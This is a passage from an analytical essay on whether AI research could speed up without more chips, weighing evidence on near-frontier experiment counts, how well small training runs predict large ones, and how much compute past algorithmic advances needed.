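| Installed Nvidia chips, since 2020 | 2.3x | 43–54% |
| New capacity per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 38–50% |

The last row is the least reliable because it compares new chips with a training trend measured mostly before 2024. If training runs have also grown more slowly since then, the true fall is smaller. Still, Davidson's premise about the world as a whole is probably right, at least for the early 2020s.

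Longer training runs are part of the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the computing power in use at any moment of a run grew only about 3.2-fold, almost exactly as fast as total capacity. A frontier run would then have occupied a roughly constant share of the world's chips, but for longer each time. Laboratories didn't have to take chips away from experiments for this to happen, but an experiment at 1% of frontier size needed more chip-hours every year.

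### Whether to count the world's experiments or one company's

A reader of Davidson's note replied that a single company could have kept its number of experiments constant. Suppose OpenAI used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million. It can still run 500 experiments, each costing 0.1% as much as the model, if it raises its experiment budget from $500,000 to $50 million. The reader accepted that the field as a whole might be running fewer near-frontier experiments, and that less information might be flowing between the organisations that run them.

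The worldwide number of experiments would be the one that matters if laboratories learned everything from one another's experiments, but they seem to learn only a limited amount. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), two Chinese companies behind the frontier, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They can copy some of what the leaders have found, but they evidently still need to run their own experiments.

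Davidson answered that frontier runs had also grown faster than the laboratories' own compute. In 2015, he said, the biggest training runs would have used far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute, and this was no longer true. He added that he wasn't confident. Elsewhere he guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run had become "a bit smaller" over the decade, or perhaps hadn't changed. This is a much weaker claim than the one in his note, which said the number had fallen significantly worldwide.

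### Where research compute goes

Company budgets should answer this question, but few are public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, using Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI and the documents that the other two published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The two Chinese companies spent far less on R&D compute than OpenAI, but final training runs were a minority of that spending at all three.

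*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the same split directly for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development, including failed runs, took 82.2% of the GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour).

The last column of the table converts these shares into numbers of near-frontier experiments. This assumes that all of a developer's final runs make up one frontier run, and that everything else is experiments at 1% of that size.

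| Developer | Research compute | Share in final runs | Experiments at 1% of frontier size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 940 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 710 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 340 |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | 460 |

These numbers are on the high side, since some of the remaining compute generates training data or trains models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu also warn that their data measure spending, not calculations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently as the final run, OpenAI's figure would fall from 940 to 470.

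A laboratory that can run hundreds of experiments at 1% of frontier size is not obviously short of them, though most of its experiments may need to be larger than that. The table doesn't show whether the number of possible experiments has fallen. OpenAI's largest run in 2024 can't have taken more than about a tenth of its research compute spending, which is compatible with Davidson's guess. If the largest run's share had been 1% in 2015, that number would have fallen from 9,900 to 940, but nobody has published a figure for 2015. Whitfill and Wu's data don't show whether the share has changed, because they assumed the same ratio of experiment to training compute in every year. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's finances doesn't show this either, because it puts about $4.1 billion of the company's $9.7 billion in 2025 costs under training models without separating final runs from experiments.

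The only developer with measurements at two dates moved in the opposite direction to Davidson's claim. For earlier Olmo models, development took about half of the compute, enough for 100 experiments at 1% of the final runs. For Olmo 3, development compute was enough for 460 such experiments. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to a longer pipeline. The earlier work concentrated on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while Olmo 3 went through at least six stages that each needed their own experiments. But even within Olmo 3's pretraining, development took 68.5% of the compute, enough for about 220 experiments by the same measure. These figures come from one non-profit developer with models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI.

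Olmo 3 also shows a problem with measuring experiments against the whole training run. Post-training, the later stages of training, starts from a finished base model, so researchers can experiment on a full-size model without repeating pretraining. Building the 32-billion-parameter base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning it into an instruction-following model took another 7,128, so the developers could have repeated that step at full size more than 150 times with the compute used for the base model. The reasoning version took 96,561 GPU-hours, mostly because reinforcement learning makes the model generate very long answers, so the same compute would have covered only about 12 repeats. Much recent progress has come from post-training. For that work, the number of full-size experiments researchers can run may have held up better than the growth of training runs suggests, although reasoning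 models are increasing the compute each experiment needs.

Experiments now also compete with AI labour for chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The announcement doesn't give the share, but it must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, experiments and training lost about a tenth of the research compute. If it rose from 0.3% to 30%, they lost nearly a third, which matches the upper estimate of a year's fall calculated from total chip capacity. OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own. The years before 2026 are cleaner evidence for the historical test, because AI labour used hardly any research compute then.

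### Eight orders of magnitude

Another reply to Davidson's note drew a different lesson from the same history, arguing that compute and labour are not strong complements. According to the reply, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while human labour in frontier research had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit at some point, so that either researchers in 2012 would have gained almost nothing from extra colleagues or researchers today would gain almost nothing from extra chips.

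The strength of this argument depends on ρ in the CES formula. When the ratio of compute to labour changes by some factor, the relative importance of the two inputs changes by that factor to the power ρ. If labour grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, compute per unit of labour rose by 4.5 orders. With ρ = −0.4, the value Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, the relative importance of the inputs then shifts 63-fold. If labour and compute matter equally today, a 1% increase in researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.016%. If they mattered equally in 2012, a 1% increase in compute today would speed up progress by only 0.016%, and companies would be spending billions of dollars on something nearly useless. At ρ = −0.2, the shift is only eightfold and the 0.016% becomes 0.11%, which is easier to believe.

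Davidson found this a compelling objection to the version of the model that uses raw compute, and said it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that compute had become vastly cheaper relative to labour, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. The change in relative prices explains why the ratio changed, but not why both researchers and chips have stayed valuable.

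But Davidson conceded that the argument is weaker against the near-frontier version, since the number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than raw compute. He estimated that research labour had grown perhaps 100-fold over the past decade, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With a constant number of experiments and ρ = −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour reduces labour's weight from 0.50 to 0.28. Experiments become the scarcer input, but researchers still matter a good deal, which Davidson thought was roughly realistic.

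Davidson thought the best argument against this version was a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If labour and near-frontier experiments were strong complements, these researchers would be so far behind in writing code for experiments that more chips wouldn't help them. Davidson doubted that, because they could automate the search for better designs or run every experiment at large scale. He admitted that a sceptic could accept that more chips wouldn't help.

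### How much progress should have slowed

The table uses the same numbers to estimate how a shortage of experiments would have affected research over ten years. It shows research effort at the end of the decade relative to the beginning, assuming that effective labour grew tenfold and that both inputs had equal weight at the start.

| Change in near-frontier experiments | Research effort, ρ = −0.4 | Research effort, σ = 1 |
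|---|---|---|
| None (budgets keep pace with runs) | 2.4x | 3.2x |
| Halved | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| Sevenfold fall (runs outgrow chips, 4x a year) | 0.54x | 1.2x |
| 22-fold fall (4.5x a year) | 0.19x | 0.67x |

Davidson's argument works well in the bottom two rows of the column for complements. Research effort would have fallen by half or more, and progress should have slowed even further as the easier improvements ran out. Steady progress would then be hard to explain unless the returns to research were extraordinarily high. In the top two rows, effort would have grown even with complements, because there were more researchers and nearly as many experiments, so a sceptic would expect steady progress. The test therefore depends almost entirely on how far the relevant number of experiments fell. The evidence for a large fall is about the worldwide total, but the case for counting each company's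 own experiments looks stronger.

Researchers could also have made up for a shortage of large experiments by extrapolating better from small ones. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and experiment compute 3.3-fold, the extrapolation factor x had to rise about 1.36-fold a year to keep the number of useful experiments constant. Over a decade, the size of a useful experiment would have shrunk from 1% of a frontier run to about 0.045%. But a sceptic who explains steady progress this way concedes part of the argument, because AI researchers might keep improving extrapolation.

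The claim that progress has been steady is less certain than it sounds, because researchers can't observe software efficiency directly. They usually infer it from the improvement in AI capabilities that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows threefold a year for pretraining, and two estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. Each estimate is an average produced by a different method, so a moderate slowdown or acceleration could easily go undetected.

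### Steady progress on growing compute

Even if the number of near-frontier experiments fell sharply and progress didn't slow, that wouldn't show that progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, because laboratories' compute grew rapidly throughout the past decade. Cunningham and colleagues list the dependence of past algorithmic progress on growing compute among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration, partly because some improvements may help only in larger training runs. In a software explosion on fixed chips, the number of near-frontier experiments would stop falling, but compute would also stop growing, and there is no comparable period to learn from.

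Davidson's reasoning also counts against the fixed-capability rule. If software efficiency tripled each year while experiment compute grew 3.3-fold, the number of experiments at any fixed capability rose about tenfold a year. Progress didn't accelerate. Either most of the extra experiments taught researchers little, or improvements were very quickly becoming harder to find. I think this argument is about as strong as the one against near-frontier experiments, and it has the same weakness, which is that it depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

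A better test may come within a few years. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers can't make runs larger by making them longer. They could let training compute grow more slowly, and the number of near-frontier experiments would then fall more slowly or stop falling. Or they could put a larger share of their chips into each run, leaving fewer for experiments. If a laboratory moved chips away from experiments in this way and its software progress didn't slow, that would be stronger evidence against the near-frontier rule than the worldwide figures are, provided the laboratory published how it divided its compute.

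## How well small runs predict large ones

Researchers can measure the extrapolation factor x, at least for particular kinds of question. They use small training runs to predict the result of a larger one, then carry out the larger run and compare. The measured x is the compute of the larger run divided by that of the largest run used to make the prediction. Published values range from about 1 to 100,000, depending on what researchers try to predict.

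### Fitting curves to small runs

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method would beat its current one in a run of 10,000 units of compute. It trains a model with each method at 1, 10 and 100 units. Each time it records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It then fits a curve, called a scaling law, to each method's results:

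loss = floor + b / C^α

C is compute, α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and b sets the height of the curve. The floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula.

Suppose the current method's loss follows 2 + 1/C^0.10 and the new method's follows 2 + 1.15/C^0.12. The last column of the table divides the new method's loss above the floor of 2 by the current method's.

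| Compute | Loss, current method | Loss, new method | Ratio above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.150 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.872 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.662 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 2.501 | 2.502 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 2.398 | 2.381 | 0.96 |

The new method is worse in all three small runs, so a laboratory that tested only one size would reject it. Testing all three shows that it is catching up. Two methods with the same floor and the same α also converge but never cross, so a narrowing gap alone isn't enough to predict a crossing. Here, though, the ratio in the last column falls by about 4.5% with each tenfold increase in compute, which puts the crossing just above 1,000 units. The largest small run used 1% of the final run's compute, so x is 100.

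The prediction is sensitive to small measurement errors, though. If the laboratory's measurement of the new method's loss at 100 units is 0.01 too high, and it estimates the floor from its three results, the fitted curve predicts a loss of 2.422 at 10,000 units and the laboratory picks the wrong method. If it already knows that the floor is 2, the curve predicts 2.391 despite the same error, and the laboratory picks the right one.

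Leaving out the floor altogether is worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a curve without one underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats, the usual unit of loss. Adding the floor cut the average prediction error from 22% to 6% for models trained on one version of the data, and from 22% to 10% for models trained on another.

### Carrying settings over to a larger model

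A comparison between methods is fair only if each uses good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The best learning rate depends on scale. The formula fitted in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) implies that a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, needs about a quarter of the learning rate.

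Searching for the best settings at full size would take far too much compute. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and initial weights to a model's width (the number of units in each layer). The rules are meant to keep every layer learning at a useful rate at any width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes how the best settings tend to stabilise under these rules as width increases.

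In practice, developers search for good settings on a narrow model and rescale them by the ratio of the widths. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found a learning rate of 0.0028 for a small image model with a width of 128. For a model six times as wide, its rules divide the learning rate of the main weight matrices by six, to about 0.00047, and the size of their initial weights by the square root of six. The wide model needs no search of its own. (The rule varies with the training algorithm. One example in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) divides the learning rate by the square root of the width ratio instead.)

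The settings carried over well to wider image models with about the same number of layers, but a much deeper model learned poorly with them. Researchers have since extended the rules to depth, with mixed results at larger sizes. Zhou and colleagues used μP to transfer settings from a language model with 2 billion parameters to one with 12 billion. Although this was only a sixfold increase, the larger model did consistently better on two exam-style benchmarks with a learning rate from their own fitted formula. The comparison slightly favours the formula, because they fitted it to models of up to 3 billion parameters, while the μP settings came from a model with 2 billion.

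Hyperparameter transfer reduces the compute needed for tuning, which makes small experiments more reliable, but it doesn't predict which of two methods will perform better at full size.

### Predicting the loss

Some of the largest extrapolations come from developers who predict the result of a recipe they have already chosen. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. Outside language modeling, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and predicted the results of five larger models. The largest used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit, and the predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

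The closer two competing methods are, the more accurate a laboratory's predictions must be. In the worked example, the methods differ by 0.017 at full size. An error of 0.26%, or about 0.006, would be small enough to still identify the better method, but an error of 0.66% would be nearly as large as the difference. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to language models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict models up to 20 times larger. It describes the law as transferring cleanly, but the typical error was about 8%, or 0.19 in the example. That may be accurate enough for planning how much data to buy, but not for choosing between two similar methods, unless the errors affect both methods equally and cancel out.

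*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and New York University, examines why very small runs have a poor reputation. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million, which takes about 64 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. They found no scaling law when they tried 4 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size. With 64 combinations, a law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

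Small models need such a long search because good settings are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

The search changes what a reading of 64 means. If each of the 256 combinations requires one training run at each of the four small sizes, the whole search uses about five times as much compute as the run it predicts. The same search would use about a third of the compute of a run at 1 billion parameters and a tiny fraction of that of a frontier run, so in principle its compute becomes negligible as the target run grows. But predicting larger runs from the same small ones requires extrapolating much further, which Lourie and colleagues found unreliable. When they repeated the fit on independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors.

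They also tried the method on a real design choice: whether to place a transformer's normalisation layers (which keep its internal values in a stable range) before or after its main calculations. The field originally took nearly three years to settle this. They fitted curves at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million, using 16 times as much compute. Placing the layers before the calculations worked better as models grew, which is the accepted answer.

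However, the extrapolated curves alone didn't show which design was better. With a separate floor for each design, the rejected one appeared to overtake the accepted one at sizes beyond those tested, but with a shared floor it stayed behind. The researchers chose the accepted design partly because the alternative was harder to tune. They also knew the right answer in advance, whereas a laboratory testing a new idea has to make the same judgement without knowing the answer.

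### Choosing training data

An accurate prediction for one recipe doesn't show that a laboratory chose the best one, because laboratories rarely train the rejected recipes at full size. Magnusson and colleagues trained every candidate at full size, although their full size was only 1 billion parameters. They used 25 collections of text and 14 model sizes, with three random starting points for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. They then measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two collections would give the higher average performance on ten question-answering benchmarks at full size.

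Comparisons based on models of 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. At that rate, they would be wrong for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs. All the models were trained on the same amount of data per parameter, so compute rises with the square of model size, and x is about 44.

Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in experiment compute. So no single size separates informative experiments from uninformative ones. A value of x means little unless the accuracy is also given, because a laboratory that can tolerate more mistakes has a larger x.

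Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions than a comparison at one size for the same compute, although the worked example suggests that curve fitting should do better. The success of single-size comparisons suggests that few curves cross, yet the measured curves crossed often, and real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Repeated runs at 1 billion parameters could vary by up to two percentage points on most benchmarks. With that much noise, the extra information from a fitted slope may not be worth the extra runs.

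How well small runs predicted large ones varied far more between benchmarks than between methods. Models trained with 1/100,000 of the compute gave useful predictions on a set of easy school science questions, but on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, no run much smaller than the full one gave predictions noticeably better than guessing.

Small models rarely write correct programs, so counting their successes gives almost no information. Measuring the probability they assign to a correct program made two coding benchmarks about 80% predictable. With this kind of measure, several benchmarks were more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the compute (an x of 10,000). Even with it, predictions for two mathematics benchmarks remained close to guesswork.

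Another change to small experiments produced a similar gain. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation between rankings of data recipes from small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used ordinary learning rates, and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. Because the experiments were no larger, this is the strongest support here for the idea that AI researchers could raise x by being clever.

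The best setting for some training choices changes with even a small increase in scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how often to repeat a limited dataset. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80 million, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats. Using the smaller model to choose between the two would therefore have made the larger model much worse.

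### From loss to useful abilities

Developers care about loss mainly because it tends to track what models can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no trend.

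The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), has a more optimistic title but compatible findings. It accurately predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average performance across tasks, but its predictions for single tasks were much noisier. A laboratory might therefore forecast its next model's overall performance fairly well without knowing whether the model will be able to do a particular task.

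Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text researchers use to measure loss can reverse which training data looks better. Performance on one common-sense quiz improved smoothly with scale in one laboratory's study and erratically in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues caution that better measurement may remove some of these problems, as the gains from measuring probabilities suggest.

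Davidson doubts that experiments at the scale of GPT-2 could have led to reasoning models, and the same doubt applies to any ability that appears only above a certain size. König and colleagues call such abilities an important conceptual challenge for small experiments. For these abilities, x could be very large for a laboratory whose frontier runs are well past the threshold, but close to 1 for the first laboratory to reach it.

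### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether its results are predictable. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on mathematics problems. Since it can't rise forever, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

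pass rate = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the rise.

For a model of 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 45,000. In these cases x is only 2 and 2.8, and predicting the rest of a run from its beginning is an easier test than predicting it from a separate small experiment. The researchers chose their recipe using runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the longest run, but they ran only the winning recipe to 100,000.

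Here too, performance curves crossed, so the setup that led early could finish behind. Training on smaller batches of problems gave better results at first but a lower ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some design choices became unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a shorter test would have missed the instability.

It can be hard to judge a change from one experiment. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the larger one. A laboratory that tested only the finished recipe on the smaller model might have dropped the change to save compute.

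*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tries to predict the results of reinforcement learning from a model's size and pretraining. In its hardest test, it predicts results for its largest model, with 680 million parameters, from models of up to 200 million, a 3.4-fold difference in size. It cautions that forecasts for models of 1 or 2 billion parameters would be at least as uncertain. Khatri and colleagues list training for agents, which act over many steps, as a possible future use of their method, so their measurements don't cover it.

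### What researchers expect from smaller experiments

In March 2024, Forethought asked five researchers how much time a fully automated company would save if its AI workers found ways to run every experiment at the smallest possible scale. One expected the experimental part of a project to go 5% faster, another 15 to 20% faster, and one ten times as fast. The other two gave no number for this speed-up. One of them expected it to be massive, and the other thought smaller experiments would help more than eliminating all bugs, which they expected to make experiments 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

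If the time an experiment takes is proportional to its compute, these answers imply anything from almost no change in x to a tenfold increase. Even a tenfold increase would offset only about a year and a half of growth in frontier training compute at its past pace.

One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3, and suggested choosing the smallest scale that still gives useful information. That is already standard practice to some extent, which may explain the low estimates. The sample is tiny, and the interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks. Epoch AI also published interviews with AI researchers in 2024, but according to Forethought, those were about which research tasks AI might automate and when.

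### Whether x grows with the frontier

The readings are easiest to compare side by side.

| What the small runs predicted | Reading of x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of DeepSeek's chosen recipe, cited by König and colleagues | 1,000 | Accurate |
| Loss of particle-physics models, *Predict before you train* | 113 | Within 0.7% |
| Loss of small language models, Lourie and colleagues (2026) | 64 | Accurate after a very long search for settings |
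| Better of two data collections on average, Magnusson and colleagues | 44 | Right about 80% of the time |
| Better of two data collections on one benchmark, Magnusson and colleagues | About 1 to 100,000 | Depends on the benchmark |
| Later progress of a reinforcement learning run, Khatri and colleagues | 2 to 2.8 | Close match |

The factor is large for pretraining loss when the recipe stays the same, and for benchmarks on which even tiny models show measurable differences. It is small for abilities that small models lack, and for reinforcement learning in the tests published so far. The small factors for reinforcement learning may partly reflect a lack of tests at larger ones, since a successful prediction at a factor of 2 doesn't show that a prediction at a factor of 20 would fail.

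None of these studies shows x growing as the frontier moves. Researchers would have to repeat the same kind of comparison for successively larger target runs, increasing the size of the experiments by a smaller factor, and find that the predictions stayed just as accurate. The existing results answer different questions and use different standards of accuracy, so ordering them by date wouldn't reveal a trend. Most also come from runs far below the frontier. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/100,000 of a 10^26-operation run.

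The closest thing to evidence comes from Lourie and colleagues, and it is mixed. Small models are hard to tune because of their absolute size, so a laboratory could stop worrying about tuning once its experiments passed a certain size, however large frontier runs became. That would let x grow. But errors in the fitted curves increase the further researchers extrapolate, which would force experiments to keep pace with the frontier. The first effect suggests a tracking exponent τ near 0 and the second a τ near 1, and nobody has measured which effect is larger at frontier scale.

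AI companies train larger models with every new generation, so they could publish how far they extrapolated each time and how accurate they were.

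## Improvements that appear only at large scale

In the scaling-law example, the new method did worse than the old one in every small run and better in the large one. With 100 units of compute, it only matched what the old method would have done with 62. With 10,000 units, it matched the old method with about 15,600, and with a million units it would match the old method with 3.9 million. Researchers call the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's, at equal performance, the compute-equivalent gain. Here it rises from 0.62 to 1.6 and then to 3.9. But a laboratory with precise measurements could have found the method using runs of 100 units or less.

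The value of an improvement at large scale is therefore a poor guide to the size of experiment needed to find it. The near-frontier rule holds if researchers can't recognise good ideas without large experiments. If they can recognise good ideas in small runs, but the ideas help only in large ones, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could run all the experiments it needs and still get stuck, because it couldn't do a training run large enough to benefit from what it found. Studies of past progress have mostly measured the value of improvements, but people often cite them as evidence of the scale needed to find those improvements.

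### The XLab study

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) presented research by Josephson's team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, which divided algorithmic advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances help both small and larger models. Compute-dependent advances help only with a lot of compute, and at small scale they have little effect or even do harm.

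*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies advances partly by where they appeared in successive GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models. An algorithm found only in the largest models looked compute-dependent, while one found in models of all sizes looked compute-independent. The researchers then tested several algorithms on a version of GPT-2 reduced from 1.5 billion parameters to 165 million. Three compute-independent algorithms together gave a gain of about 3.5x: layer normalisation, rotary embeddings (which tell the model the order of words) and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer relates words to one another). The paper reports that the compute-dependent advances did nothing for the small model or slightly hurt it.

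Josephson credits compute-dependent advances such as the transformer with gains of 10–50x or more at large scale, and with perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The 99% is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Because gains multiply, it is natural to compare them by their logarithms, and on that basis a 50x gain alongside a 3.5x gain accounts for about 76% of the total. His main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share. He argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

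He also answers Davidson's argument that progress hasn't slowed despite fewer near-frontier experiments. He says that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, and that runs of that size probably give enough signal to identify compute-dependent advances without constant runs at the frontier. This is a weaker claim than the near-frontier rule, because the experiments grow with the frontier but stay well below it, so the tracking exponent τ would be between 0 and 1.

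Josephson acknowledges that the test model was small, that the classification relied on the literature instead of tests at several sizes, and that the team measured pretraining loss and left out post-training, inference-time techniques and changes in data. Tests at a single model size can't show whether a gain grows with scale, so the evidence for compute-dependence comes almost entirely from the literature.

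### The reply about 10^19 operations

A commenter on the article objected that what matters is whether researchers can find improvements with small experiments, even if the improvements work better at large scale. The three largest advances in the study were the transformer, mixture of experts (a network divided into parts, only a few of which process each word) and multi-query attention. According to the commenter, researchers first found all three using about 10^19 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used in the frontier runs of 2025. One H100 at its full rated speed could do 10^19 operations in about three hours.

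The commenter also noticed that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent advance in the experiments. It reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and nobody expects it to reduce training loss, so finding no such reduction reveals little. The memory saved at large scale is also easy to calculate without training anything.

The objection to Josephson's wording is right, at least for the transformer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 operations. The gain was also visible at about that scale, since Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report that the XLab paper itself estimates a 20–50x gain from the transformer at around 10^19 operations.

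But the gap of seven orders of magnitude is between an experiment from 2017 and a training run from 2025. If frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2017 used between about 3 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 operations. The transformer experiments together used 3% to 16% as much compute, so they were close to the frontier at the time. Their success shows that an algorithm can stay useful as training runs grow by many orders of magnitude, but not that a laboratory today could find a comparable algorithm with a ten-millionth of a frontier run's compute.

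The versions that developers use now also took more compute. Barnett's figure is 1.2 × 10^23 operations for DeepSeek's form of mixture of experts and 1.9 × 10^21 for grouped-query attention, a descendant of multi-query attention. The commenter accepted that modern versions probably rely on larger experiments, but doubted that they improve much on the originals. He also pointed out that large single advances are unrepresentative because they are easier to spot, so researchers tend to find them early and at small scale.

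He still thought compute mattered. He guessed that cutting a laboratory's compute to a fifth would make its algorithmic progress about half as fast with human researchers and 3.5 times slower with AI researchers, because AI researchers need chips to run on as well as for experiments.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the capacity of the hardware they ran on. For nine of the 36, the experiments took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are ways of spreading a training run over many chips without changing the mathematics. Their inventors needed a lot of hardware, but only briefly, because they knew the trained model would be the same without having to finish a training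 run.

Among the other innovations, compute per paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95% range 1.86 to 3.38). Frontier training compute grew faster, so the typical paper used a shrinking fraction of a frontier run.

These growth rates allow a rough estimate of τ. If software efficiency triples each year and frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold, the effective size of the frontier run grows 13.5-fold a year and that of the experiments grows 7.6-fold (3 × 2.53). Since 13.5^0.78 is 7.6, τ is about 0.78, and Barnett's range gives 0.66 to 0.89. If r is 2.4, Forethought's median, and labour and experiments are complements, progress on fixed chips slows down when τ is above 0.58.

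The estimate deserves little weight, however, because it measures the compute researchers used, whereas τ concerns the compute they needed. Barnett finds that papers used more operations when their authors had more hardware, and he expects that researchers with less would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. That would make 0.78 too high. But his figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. If those grew faster than the published experiments, 0.78 could be too low. His data also describe whole papers, which may contain many experiments or only a few.

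Barnett then finds that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under a legal cap on compute equal to what was used to train GPT-2, or under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the trends continued to 2028, though, the median innovation with non-negligible compute would take 10^24 operations, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow progress, even though developers used 10 to 100 times more for frontier models in 2025.

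The simulation counts innovations without weighing their usefulness, and it covers only their discovery. The transformer falls well under the cap, since its inventors used hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. But researchers who could never train anything larger than GPT-2 would have got only part of the transformer's benefit.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

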